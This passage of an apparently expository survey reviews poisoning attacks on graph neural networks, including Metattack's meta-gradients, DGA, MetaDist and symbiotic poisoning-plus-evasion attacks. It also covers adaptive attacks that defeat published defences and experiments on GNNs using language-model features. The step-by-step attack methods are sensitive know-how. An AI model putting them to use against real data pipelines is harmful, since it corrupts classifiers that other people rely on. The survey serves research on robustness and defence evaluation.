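$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t,A).$$

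A change to $A$ affects the attacker's loss in two ways, which the chain rule separates:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}(\theta_T,A)}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The meta-gradient is the sum of a direct effect and a training effect. The direct effect, $\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}/\partial A$, comes through the averages that the trained model computes. The training effect, the product on the right, arises because training on a different graph would have led to different weights.

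The hard part is $d\theta_T/dA$. Differentiating the training step with respect to $A$, and remembering that $\theta_t$ itself depends on $A$, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=(I-\alpha H_t)\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha M_t,\qquad H_t=\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}}{\partial\theta^2},\qquad M_t=\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}}{\partial A\,\partial\theta},$$

with both second derivatives taken at $\theta_t$. The matrix $M_t$ measures how the edge changes the direction of the current step. The factor $I-\alpha H_t$ carries forward the shifts from earlier steps. The random starting weights don't depend on the graph, so $d\theta_0/dA=0$. After one step the derivative is $-\alpha M_0$, and after two it is $-\alpha(I-\alpha H_1)M_0-\alpha M_1$. Continuing like this for all $T$ steps is called unrolling the training.

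Backpropagation works through the training steps from last to first and needs only products of derivative matrices with vectors. It therefore avoids writing out $d\theta_T/dA$, which for Cora-ML would have about 159 billion entries (7.9 million matrix entries times some 20,000 weights). Zügner and Günnemann use 100 steps with momentum, which adds a term to the recursion, but the same method works.

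In the four-node example from the introduction, the edge *b*–*c* causes an error on *t*, which has no edges. If that edge has strength $w$ between 0 and 1, the value of *b* is $(1-0.2w)/(1+w)$. At $w=0$, this value falls at a rate of 1.2, and the threshold, which is half of it, falls at a rate of 0.6. The edge has no direct effect on *t* and affects it only through training, by lowering the threshold. An attacker who looks only at the direct effect would miss that *b*–*c* can harm *t*.

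The example also shows that a gradient can misestimate the effect of adding or deleting an edge. The gradient is the rate of change at the edge's present state, but the rate can change as the edge moves to the other state. A constant rate of 0.6 would bring the threshold down from 0.5 to −0.1 at $w=1$, while the true value is 0.2. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* identifies the same error in real graphs, and a second error that comes from the random starting weights. The paper reports the gradients for two edges over 500 retrainings of a surrogate. The edge that did more damage had the higher average gradient, about 0.007 against 0.004, but the ranges overlapped, so a single training run could rank the two edges wrongly.

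### Choosing one edge at a time

Adding the gradient to $A$ would produce a table full of fractional edges, which is not a graph anyone could upload. Zügner and Günnemann instead use the gradient to rank whole changes. With $g_{uv}$ for the entry of the meta-gradient belonging to nodes $u$ and $v$, the score is

$$S(u,v)=g_{uv}\,(1-2a_{uv}).$$

If no edge joins the two nodes, then $a_{uv}=0$ and the score is the gradient itself. If an edge joins them, the attack can only lower the entry from 1 to 0, so the factor becomes −1 and flips the gradient's sign. For example, a gradient of −0.5 on an existing edge means strengthening the edge would reduce the loss. Removing it should therefore increase the loss, and its score is +0.5.

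(Zügner and Günnemann's main text defines the score with the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$, which the attacker wants to minimise, and then picks the highest score. Taken literally, that would help the victim. Their algorithm listing uses the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$, as here.)

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
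2. Train a new surrogate from random weights on the current graph.
3. Compute the meta-gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$ by backpropagating through that training run.
4. Add or delete the edge with the highest score among the changes that the constraints allow.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

One training run therefore estimates a score for each of the 3.9 million pairs of nodes in Cora-ML, whereas an exact comparison would take one run per pair. With a 5% budget, the whole attack takes 399 runs, one per change. The drawbacks are that every score is an estimate and that the attacker commits to each change before considering the next. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) combines meta-gradients with a different search, Meta-PGD, which keeps edges fractional for longer and can revise early choices.

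### Two cheaper approximations

Zügner and Günnemann also adapt two shortcuts from meta-learning, a field that uses similar gradients to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly.

The first-order approximation ignores how changes to the graph affect the trained weights, which is the effect that distinguishes poisoning from evasion. The surrogate still trains on the current graph, but the attacker then treats its weights as constants and differentiates only the final loss. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), the same omission in meta-learning leaves a bias that is impossible to eliminate.

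The summed-gradient approximation takes a gradient at every step of training and adds them up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\lambda\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\tilde\theta_t,A)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}(\tilde\theta_t,A)\right].$$

The tilde means the attacker treats the weights at each step as constants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two objectives. The idea comes from Reptile, a method from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018). An edge scores highly if strengthening it would have increased the loss through much of training, not just at the end. The sum leaves out how a change at one step would have altered the weights at later steps. Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge that it has no direct connection to the meta-gradient formula and offer it as a heuristic.

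### Why memory grows with the square of the graph

A victim can store Cora-ML as a list of 7,981 edges, but the attacker needs a table of $N^2$ scores because it may link any two nodes. Computing the exact meta-gradient also requires storing the weights from each of the $T$ training steps. Zügner and Günnemann give the total memory as $O(N^2+T|\theta|)$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights, and the computation for each meta-gradient as $O(TN^2)$.

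On Cora-ML, the table has 7.9 million entries and the weight history has about 2 million. The summed-gradient approximation doesn't need the weight history, so by this formula it saves only about a fifth of the memory. The saving may be larger in practice, because software that differentiates through 100 steps usually keeps other intermediate results too.

Both versions still have the $N^2$ term. At the usual four bytes per entry, one copy of the table takes about 1.6 gigabytes for 20,000 nodes and four terabytes for a million. Zügner and Günnemann give about 20,000 nodes as the limit for a commodity graphics card. At that size they report only an approximate attack, with 30 training steps, on the PubMed citation graph. It raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%.

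The Metattack paper suggests saving memory by discarding unpromising node pairs in advance, but leaves this to future work. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) later proposed attacks that avoid the full table of node pairs by optimising random blocks of its entries. One of them, a local attack, ran on a graph with 111 million nodes.

### Results with 5% of the edges changed

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in each graph and left the rest unlabelled. They ran every attack on five random splits and trained each victim model ten times on each poisoned graph. The victim models were the same three types as in the Nettack experiments.

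The main baseline is DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally". For each change, it randomly chooses whether to delete an edge between two nodes of the same class or add one between nodes of different classes. It uses the true labels of all nodes, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The name comes from *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016), where it was advice for groups that want to hide from software that detects tightly linked communities. Members cut some links among themselves and add new ones to outsiders, which they can do without technical skill or a map of the network. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the community-hiding version as a baseline.

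The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified. "Summed" is the summed-gradient approximation with $\lambda=0.5$, and "Oracle" is the meta-gradient attack using the true test labels instead of guessed ones.

| Graph | Victim | Clean | DICE | First-order | Summed | Meta-Train | Meta-Self | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
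| Cora-ML | CLN | 17.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 28.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 32.9 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 | 25.6 |
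| PolBlogs | CLN | 7.6 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 59.0 | 52.3 |

Against the GCN on Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the error from 16.6% to 24.5%. Its 399 edge changes caused about 200 more papers to be misclassified, compared with about 35 for DICE. The first-order attack did even worse than DICE, although it retrained its surrogate after every change. Nettack could ignore how edge changes affect training because it attacked a single target, but ignoring this in an attack on the whole classifier left it with almost no effect.

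Summing the gradients kept some of the attack's effect, but how much depended on $\lambda$ and the dataset. With $\lambda=0.5$, it had almost no effect on the GCN on Citeseer. With $\lambda=1$, which uses only the training loss, it raised the error to 31.9% on Citeseer but only to 11.9% on PolBlogs.

Meta-Self was not always the strongest attack. On Citeseer, it had no effect on DeepWalk, while DICE raised DeepWalk's error by more than four points. Zügner and Günnemann also ran Nettack as a global attack by applying it to one randomly chosen target after another. It finished within three days only on Citeseer, where it raised DeepWalk's error to 41.2%, the highest of any attack they tried there. It raised the GCN's error to 31.9%, less than Meta-Self did but more than Meta-Train.

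The attack's effect also depends heavily on the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self left the GCN's error on Cora-ML at 17.0%, within the margin of uncertainty of the clean result. With 10% changed, the error was 34.5% under Meta-Self and 37.3% under Meta-Train. The guessed labels, which helped at the 5% budget, had no clear advantage at 10%.

On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges made both the GCN and the CLN less accurate than a logistic regression that uses only the words in each paper, so the owner of such a graph would do better to ignore the links. But the links added little accuracy even before the attack. The logistic regression was more accurate than the attacked CLN (67.8%) and less accurate than the clean GCN (71.5%), so the clean GCN's advantage over it was less than four percentage points.

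### Where the damage comes from

About 81% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML added edges. Of all changes, 71.4% added edges between different classes and 15.3% deleted edges within a class, as one would expect in a homophilous graph. The remaining 13.3% added edges within a class or deleted edges between classes.

DICE also links nodes of different classes, and with perfect knowledge of the labels, but it is far less successful. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that linking different classes can't by itself explain the damage Metattack does. This holds even though DICE presumably makes about half of its changes by deletion and so adds fewer edges between classes at the same budget. With a 10% budget it would add about 400 of them, more than the roughly 285 that Meta-Self adds with 5%, yet its error was still only 19.5%. The choice of which nodes to link therefore matters too.

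They didn't find out why those choices work. The attack chose nodes with few links, and pairs far apart in the graph, slightly more often than others. Choosing nodes with few links makes sense, because a new neighbour has a larger share in an average over few neighbours. None of the measures they tried clearly separated added edges from original ones, but they didn't compare the features of linked papers, a check that later worked for Jo and colleagues.

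The experiment with clean and poisoned weights described in the introduction shows more clearly how the attack works. Zügner and Günnemann's full results, for Cora-ML with 25% of the edges changed, also include the poisoned weights on the poisoned graph.

| Weights trained on | Accuracy on the clean graph | Accuracy on the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 85% | 83% |
| Poisoned graph | 52% | 49% |

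The direct effect of the altered edges, shown across each row, is a drop of two or three points, while the effect of training on them, shown down each column, is a drop of 33 or 34. This explains why the first-order attack, which optimised only the direct effect, failed. It also means that a victim who discovers the attack has to retrain the model as well as restore the original edges.

### An attack computed from 30% of the nodes

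An attacker is unlikely to know the whole graph, so Zügner and Günnemann also tested one who sees only part of it. They started with the labelled nodes, added randomly chosen neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes, computed the attack on that subgraph, and made the same changes in the full graph. The table compares the resulting error with the error caused by an attacker who sees the whole graph, with 10% changes in both cases.

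| Graph | Victim | Clean | Attacker sees 30% of nodes | Attacker sees all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6 | 21.2 | 34.5 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 17.3 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5 | 28.7 | 38.6 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 28.3 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

For the GCN on Citeseer, the difference of 0.2 points is smaller than the uncertainty, so the results do not fully support Zügner and Günnemann's description of a consistent increase in error across datasets and models. On Cora-ML, the attacker with partial knowledge added about a quarter as much error to the GCN as the attacker with full knowledge did. The attacker with partial knowledge still had every training label and a sample of the labelled nodes' neighbours, which is probably the most useful part of the graph for distorting the weights.

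### What the true labels add

Metattack is a heuristic, so it doesn't always find the most damaging attack. Against the GCN on Cora-ML, Meta-Self reached an error of 24.5% without the true test labels, while the oracle, which had them, reached only 21.0%. The oracle did better in five of the nine rows of the results table and worse in the other four. A method that always found the best attack would never do worse with the labels, because an attacker who has them can ignore them and use guesses instead. The 24.5% is therefore not an upper bound on the error that 399 changes can cause.

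Part of the reason may be the loss function. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) points out that the gradient of cross-entropy gives each node a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the label used in the loss. A node with $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 10, and a node with $p = 0.4$ gets 2.5. The attack therefore tends to use its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, which adds no new errors.

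This could hurt the oracle more than Meta-Self. The oracle uses the true labels, so the nodes that the surrogate gets wrong on the clean graph have large weights from the start, whereas the surrogate initially agrees with nearly all of the guessed labels that Meta-Self uses. This is a conjecture, and the results fit it only partly. The oracle did better than Meta-Self on PolBlogs, where the clean GCN makes few errors, but the two were nearly equal on Citeseer, where the GCN makes the most.

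Two more results in the 2019 paper suggest that the search is far from optimal. When the attacker could change features as well as edges on Citeseer, with the same total budget of 10%, the GCN's error was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% for edges alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the extra options didn't help. When Zügner and Günnemann simulated only 10 training steps instead of 100, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 29.7%, although the shorter simulation is a worse model of the victim's training. On Citeseer, the shorter simulation did less damage, with an error of 29.9% against 34.6%.

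Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* repeated the comparison on Cora-ML with a 5% budget and found a GCN error of 16.0% on the clean graph, 17.5% after DICE and 23.8% after Meta-Self. Its own attack, which averages out some of the errors in the gradients, reached 26.0%. Other work, such as *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024), corrects the meta-gradient's bias towards changes near the training nodes.

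## Edge attacks tested on newer and defended models

Since 2019, researchers have worked on improving how Metattack's gradient ranks edges, the loss it maximises and its slow search. They have also tested edge attacks on models built to resist them and, in 2026, on models whose node features come from language models.

### The pull towards labelled nodes

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* found that meta-gradients favour edges near the training nodes. This happens because the training loss is a sum over labelled nodes, and in a two-layer model each node's loss depends only on the graph within two steps of it. An edge between two nodes that are both farther than that from every labelled node can't alter any training step, so $M_t=0$ for that pair in the formula for the training effect, and only the direct effect remains. The direct effect was a small part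 of the damage in the Cora-ML experiment with clean and poisoned weights, so such edges rarely get a high score.

The preference is partly justified, because the victim model also trains only on labelled nodes. But it can make the attacker overlook edges that would do more harm by mixing up the features of unlabelled nodes.

The 2024 attack, Metacon, adds a contrastive loss to the surrogate. Such a loss generally trains a model to give two altered copies of a node similar representations and different nodes dissimilar ones. The loss needs no labels, so edges among unlabelled nodes can also influence the surrogate's weights. The drawback is that the surrogate trains differently from the victim.

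Peng and Xu compared Metacon with Meta-Self, changing 5% of the edges. Against a GCN, both versions of Metacon did more damage than Meta-Self on three of four graphs and about 1.6 points less on the fourth, Cora. Against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, both versions did more damage than Meta-Self on all four graphs.

### Relaxing every edge at once

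Metattack retrains its surrogate after each change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, avoid this by optimising all the edges together. Their attack, DGA, replaces the adjacency matrix with a matrix of scores $Q$, one per pair of nodes, where a higher score makes an edge more likely. It runs as follows:

1. Train a surrogate once on the clean graph, giving weights $\theta$.
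2. Draw a sparse graph at random from the current scores, with a few edges per node.
3. Take one training step on that graph, $\hat\theta=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$, as a stand-in for full retraining.
4. Move all the scores in the direction that increases the victim's expected errors, and return to step 2.
5. Compare the final scores with the original graph, draw as many edge changes as the budget allows, and keep the best of several draws.

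The attack uses the budget only in its last step, so one run works for every budget. The table shows the accuracy of a retrained GCN after changes to 5% of the edges. For DGA, it uses the simpler of the two versions.

| Graph | Clean | DICE | Meta-Self | DGA | Time, Meta-Self / DGA | Memory, Meta-Self / DGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 114 s / 14 s | 17.6 GB / 1.3 GB |
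| Cora | 83.6 | 81.5 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 172 s / 15 s | 22.0 GB / 1.6 GB |
| PolBlogs | 95.0 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 87.0 | 225 s / 13 s | 18.5 GB / 1.1 GB |

DGA needs much less computation, but on PolBlogs it does no more damage than DICE. The version in the table ignores how the edges affect the single training step, much as Metattack's unsuccessful first-order approximation ignored how they affect all of training. DGA still works well on the citation graphs, where it beats Meta-Self at a 1% budget. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the effect on the training step, but it was usually slightly weaker.

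All these attacks count every edge change equally toward the budget. In practice, some changes are harder to make than others. An attacker can easily link two accounts of their own, but may have to hack an account to link two strangers. A budget can reflect this by giving each pair of nodes a weight $k_{uv}$ for difficulty and requiring $\sum_{u<v}k_{uv}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$. A greedy attacker would then rank changes by score divided by weight, so a change with score 3 and weight 6 would rank below one with score 1 and weight 1. An attack that looks strong under equal weights may exceed the budget under unequal ones.

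### Spending the budget on undecided nodes

Metattack's cross-entropy loss gives the most weight to nodes the model already gets wrong. Liu, Luo and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and built GraD, an attack that gives the most weight to nodes near the decision boundary. Peng and Xu's 2026 attack, MetaDist, does the same with a stronger signal.

MetaDist uses two surrogate models. A "teacher" is first trained on the clean graph and gives each unlabelled node a probability for every class. A "student" trains on the current poisoned graph. The attacker picks edges that increase the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, $\sum_c q_c\ln(q_c/p_c)$, where $q_c$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to class $c$.

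With two classes, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $q$ and $p$ be the probabilities that student and teacher give to the node's original class. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the student's class scores is $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy, $2q(1-q)$ for GraD, and

$$2q(1-q)\left|\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

for MetaDist. The table gives values for a teacher that is 95% sure.

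| Student's probability for the original class | Cross-entropy | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (still right) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.01 (already wrong) | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

After each change, MetaDist also adjusts the teacher by one gradient step taken from the student's training. Retraining the teacher fully would make it identical to the student, leaving no divergence to increase. Peng and Xu's tests suggest that the loss matters more than the updates. Replacing the reverse divergence with the ordinary one raised the GCN's accuracy on Cora after the attack from 67.2% to 75.0%, while keeping the teacher fixed raised it only to 68.4%. On the other three graphs, updating the teacher lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points, even though the papers' true topics never change.

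The next table gives the victim models' accuracy after an attack changes 5% of the edges. "Best earlier" is whichever of ten older attacks lowered accuracy the most in that column.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, Meta-Self | GCN, best earlier | GCN, MetaDist | GAT, best earlier | GAT, MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
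| PolBlogs | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 68.1 | 82.5 | 75.6 |
| Cora-ML | 85.6 | 80.6 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

MetaDist does the most damage in every case, though the difference is negligible against the GAT on Cora-ML. The surrogate is a GCN, so the GAT columns better indicate how well the attacks work when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture.

Rankings of older attacks are less dependable. In Peng and Xu's experiments, GraD reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 69.5%. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that it hardly worked at the same budget, with an accuracy of 82.3%. They used only the graph's largest connected component and noted that GraD's original evaluation used the whole graph. It is unclear whether this alone explains the 13-point gap.

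### Attacking before and after training

Some attackers can reach the data twice. Someone who plants links on a public website before a company collects its training data can usually plant more once the model is running. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, formulate this as a "symbiotic" attack:

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pois}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G^*)\right),\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\left(f_\theta(\hat G)\right),\quad G^*=\arg\max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(\hat G)}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ev}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde G)\right).$$

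The victim trains on the poisoned graph $\hat G$, then classifies the nodes of $G^*$, which the attacker has altered again. Both losses are the victim's, so the attacker maximises them. The attacker knows the architecture, can query the trained model and has one budget for both stages.

Erdogan and colleagues try two versions. The sequential attack uses half the budget for poisoning and the other half for an ordinary evasion attack. The joint attack simulates the later evasion at every poisoning step to produce a model that will be easy to fool.

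That simulation would need a lot of memory if each step used a full table of node pairs, since PubMed's 19,717 nodes form about 194 million pairs. Erdogan and colleagues therefore use the block method from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. The attacker holds flip probabilities for a random block of $b$ pairs and treats all other pairs as unchanged. After each gradient step, the attacker scales the probabilities back so that their sum stays within the budget, keeps the promising pairs and replaces the rest with new random ones. Memory for the search depends on $b$ instead of $N^2$. Very small blocks weaken the attack because it considers too few pairs, but increasing the block size beyond a certain point does little to strengthen it.

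The table gives accuracies for a budget of 5% of the edges, with 20 labelled nodes per class and 10% of the nodes as the test set. For the symbiotic attack, it shows the better of the two versions. In the inductive case, the test nodes join the graph only after training.

| Victim and graph | Clean | Evasion only | Poisoning only | Symbiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Citeseer | 68 | 41 | 40 | 38 |
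| GCN, Cora | 78 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| GCN, Cora, inductive | 75 | 42 | 68 | 30 |
| GCN, PubMed | 78 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| GAT, Cora | 69 | 22 | 48 | 29 |
| GAT, PubMed | 73 | 38 | 41 | 20 |

Combining the two stages helped most on PubMed, where it reduced the GAT's accuracy to 20%, compared with 38% for evasion alone. But using the whole budget for evasion did more damage than the combined attack against the GAT on Cora, and also in the inductive case.

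The 3% on PubMed came from an attack that could change about 2,200 links to cause errors on about 1,970 test papers, which is more than one change per paper. Only 60 papers had labels. In 2019, Metattack's approximate version had raised the error on PubMed by less than three points, but it attacked most of the graph and the victim model had far more labels.

### Why a transferred attack flatters a defence

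Defence papers commonly compute an attack on an undefended GCN, train the defended model on the altered graph and report the loss in accuracy. This tests the defence only against edge changes chosen to harm a different model. The accuracy on one attacked graph is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst attack the budget allows, and the worst-case accuracy can be much lower.

Before training, Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge between nodes whose features overlap too little. Attacks on a plain GCN tend to link dissimilar nodes, so the filter removes many of the added edges and the defence looks strong. In a citation graph, an attacker who knows about the filter can instead link papers from different classes that share enough words to pass it.

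*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to attack before running any experiments. The attacker knows everything, including how the defence works. To design each attack, the researchers replaced only the parts of the defence that blocked useful gradients, then tested the attack on the intact defence.

SVD-GCN needed the most ingenuity. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the graph's dominant patterns and discards most of the edges that Nettack adds. The gradient of that approximation is unstable, so the attack uses a substitute:

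$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W(A).$$

Here $\delta A$ is the attacker's change, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W(A)$ measures how well each edge fits the dominant patterns. This lets the attacker look for edges that will survive the approximation, and links to highly connected nodes worked especially well. Changing only 2% of Cora-ML's edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. A first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

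Across all seven defences, adapting the attack reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. For attacks on the whole test set, robustness is the area between two lines on a plot of accuracy against budget, one for the attacked model and one for a classifier that ignores links. The area is counted only until the attacked model becomes less accurate than that classifier. A 40% reduction in this area is not a fall of 40 points in accuracy. Almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, although the researchers had tuned them to resist the adaptive attacks. A few, including GRAND on Citeseer, kept a real advantage, though a smaller one than their papers had reported.

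These tests don't predict what an outsider could do, since few outsiders know the victim's weights and defences. A transferred attack is closer to that situation, but surviving one doesn't show that a defence is secure, and even the estimate of what an outsider could do depends on which attack is transferred. ProGNN, one of the seven defences, learns a cleaned-up version of the graph during training. In Peng and Xu's 2026 experiments on PolBlogs, its accuracy was 95.6% on the clean graph, 94.3% after Meta-Self and 85.6% after MetaDist. Both attacks were computed on a plain GCN. Peng and Xu didn't try an attack adapted to ProGNN, which might have reduced its accuracy further.

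### Victims with features from language models

In the experiments so far, a paper's features record which words it contains, or the graph has no features. A language model can instead convert the paper's abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) tests whether such features make edge poisoning less harmful.

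The 24 victim models each combine one of eight ways of producing features with one of three GNNs (GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE). Two of the eight, TAPE and KEA, use GPT-3.5 to explain a text or list its key concepts, then pass the result to a smaller language model. Three take embeddings directly from large models such as LLaMA-2. The other three, including E5-Large, use smaller models with a few hundred million parameters. The baseline uses word counts or other simple text features.

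The attacker sees the whole graph, all the texts and the training labels, but knows nothing about the victim model's architecture or weights. Ma and colleagues used four graphs: Cora, PubMed, a sample of products that Amazon customers bought together, and a sample of computer science papers from 2023 or later. They labelled 10% of the nodes for training and tested on 80%.

For attacks on the whole classifier, the high budget was 20% of the edges for Metattack and PGA, and 40% for DICE. PGA concentrates its changes on nodes whose predicted class is easy to change. For targeted attacks, including Nettack, the high budget was five changes per target, and every target had more than ten links. The victim models were trained after the graph was changed.

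The table shows the GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack with 20% of the edges changed, for the baseline and the two most robust kinds of feature.

| Graph | Simple features | TAPE | E5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 74.6 | 81.7 → 78.0 | 84.4 → 80.6 |
| PubMed | 86.2 → 74.1 | 93.1 → 84.9 | 93.1 → 84.7 |
| Amazon products | 66.0 → 63.8 | 85.9 → 84.3 | 85.0 → 83.2 |
| Recent papers | 57.7 → 51.0 | 74.5 → 71.3 | 73.1 → 70.0 |

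Ma and colleagues report that the best language-model features improved the attacked GCN's accuracy by 8% to 40% in relative terms, depending on the graph. These gains reflect better features as well as robustness. On the product graph, TAPE leads the baseline by 20.5 points after the attack, but it already led by 19.9 points beforehand. The fall in accuracy under attack is a fairer measure. On Cora, accuracy falls by 6.4 points for the baseline and 3.8 for E5-Large, and on the graph of recent papers it falls by 6.7 and 3.1 points.

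Language model features did not always help against the attack. With LLaMA-2 features on PubMed, the GCN was more accurate than the baseline on the clean graph but less accurate on the attacked graph (73.1% against 74.1%).

Results for Nettack were similar. After five changes per target, the GCN on Cora classified 58% of the targets correctly with simple features and 68% with KEA, the best alternative. SGA, the targeted attack from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, works on a small region around each target and was much harder to withstand. On the recent papers, it reduced the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 68% to 25% with simple features, from 76% to 24% with LLaMA-2 and from 78% to 44% with E5-Large.

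The choice of GNN can matter more than the choice of features. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours, so false neighbours can't dilute them. With E5-Large features on PubMed, Metattack lowered the GCN's score by more than eight points and GraphSAGE's by only 0.2. This separation is more useful when the features are good. Ma and colleagues compared PubMed papers by features alone and found that 76% of nearest neighbours were in the same class with simple features and 93% with E5-Large. A model with good features can therefore rely less on the links that the attacker corrupts.

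Metattack may not have been at full strength. With a budget of 20% of the edges, it reduced the baseline GCN's accuracy on Cora to 74.6%, while Peng and Xu report 75.2% for Meta-Self with a budget of only 5%. Differences in the graph and the data split may partly explain this.

The comparison may also favour the language models because the attack was not tailored to each victim, a problem that also makes defences look too good. Ma and colleagues gave all the victims the same altered graphs. If the attacker's surrogate used simple features, as is usual, the attack suited the baseline better than the other victims. An attacker who can read every text could build a closer surrogate by running a public language model on the texts. Still, the DICE results show that some of the extra robustness is real, because DICE uses no surrogate. With 40% of the edges changed, the GCN lost 13% to 16% of its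 clean accuracy with simple features and 6% to 11% with E5-Large.

### Whether the language models had seen the test data

A language model's training data may include the test papers, and perhaps their topics. Its features could then look robust because they contain memorized answers. Ma and colleagues included the recent papers to check for this. GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021, so they can't include those papers. The check is weaker for three of the eight feature sources, which rely on models from 2024.

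When Ma and colleagues ranked the models by relative loss of accuracy, the baseline compared better on this graph than on the other three, as would happen if the older datasets had leakage. To test the effect of leakage, they fine-tuned E5-Large on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples came from the test data, then attacked the resulting models on the recent papers. More leakage raised accuracy but hardly changed the proportion lost to an attack, and the model fine-tuned without leakage still had an advantage over the baseline.

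This is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain E5-Large's robustness. It is less conclusive for the larger models, which may have been pretrained on the older papers and on web pages that discuss and cite them.

### Filtering edges by meaning

Ma and colleagues also propose a defence that deletes an edge if the cosine similarity between its two nodes' embeddings is below a threshold. After Metattack on PubMed, this raised the GCN's accuracy with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2%, higher than its accuracy on the clean graph. The filter presumably also removed genuine citations between papers on different topics. On Cora, it made almost no difference with TAPE (78.0% before, 77.9% after) and raised accuracy by one point with E5-Large. The best threshold varies from graph to graph, and a defender who has only the poisoned graph may find it hard to choose one.

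The paper compares the filter with two older defences, RGCN and SimPGCN, but the comparison is hard to trust. Both were apparently limited to simple features. SimPGCN's accuracy on Cora was only 43% after Metattack, far below the undefended GCN's 75%. Peng and Xu measured 79% for SimPGCN on Cora after Meta-Self, though at a smaller budget, so the 43% may reflect a poor configuration.

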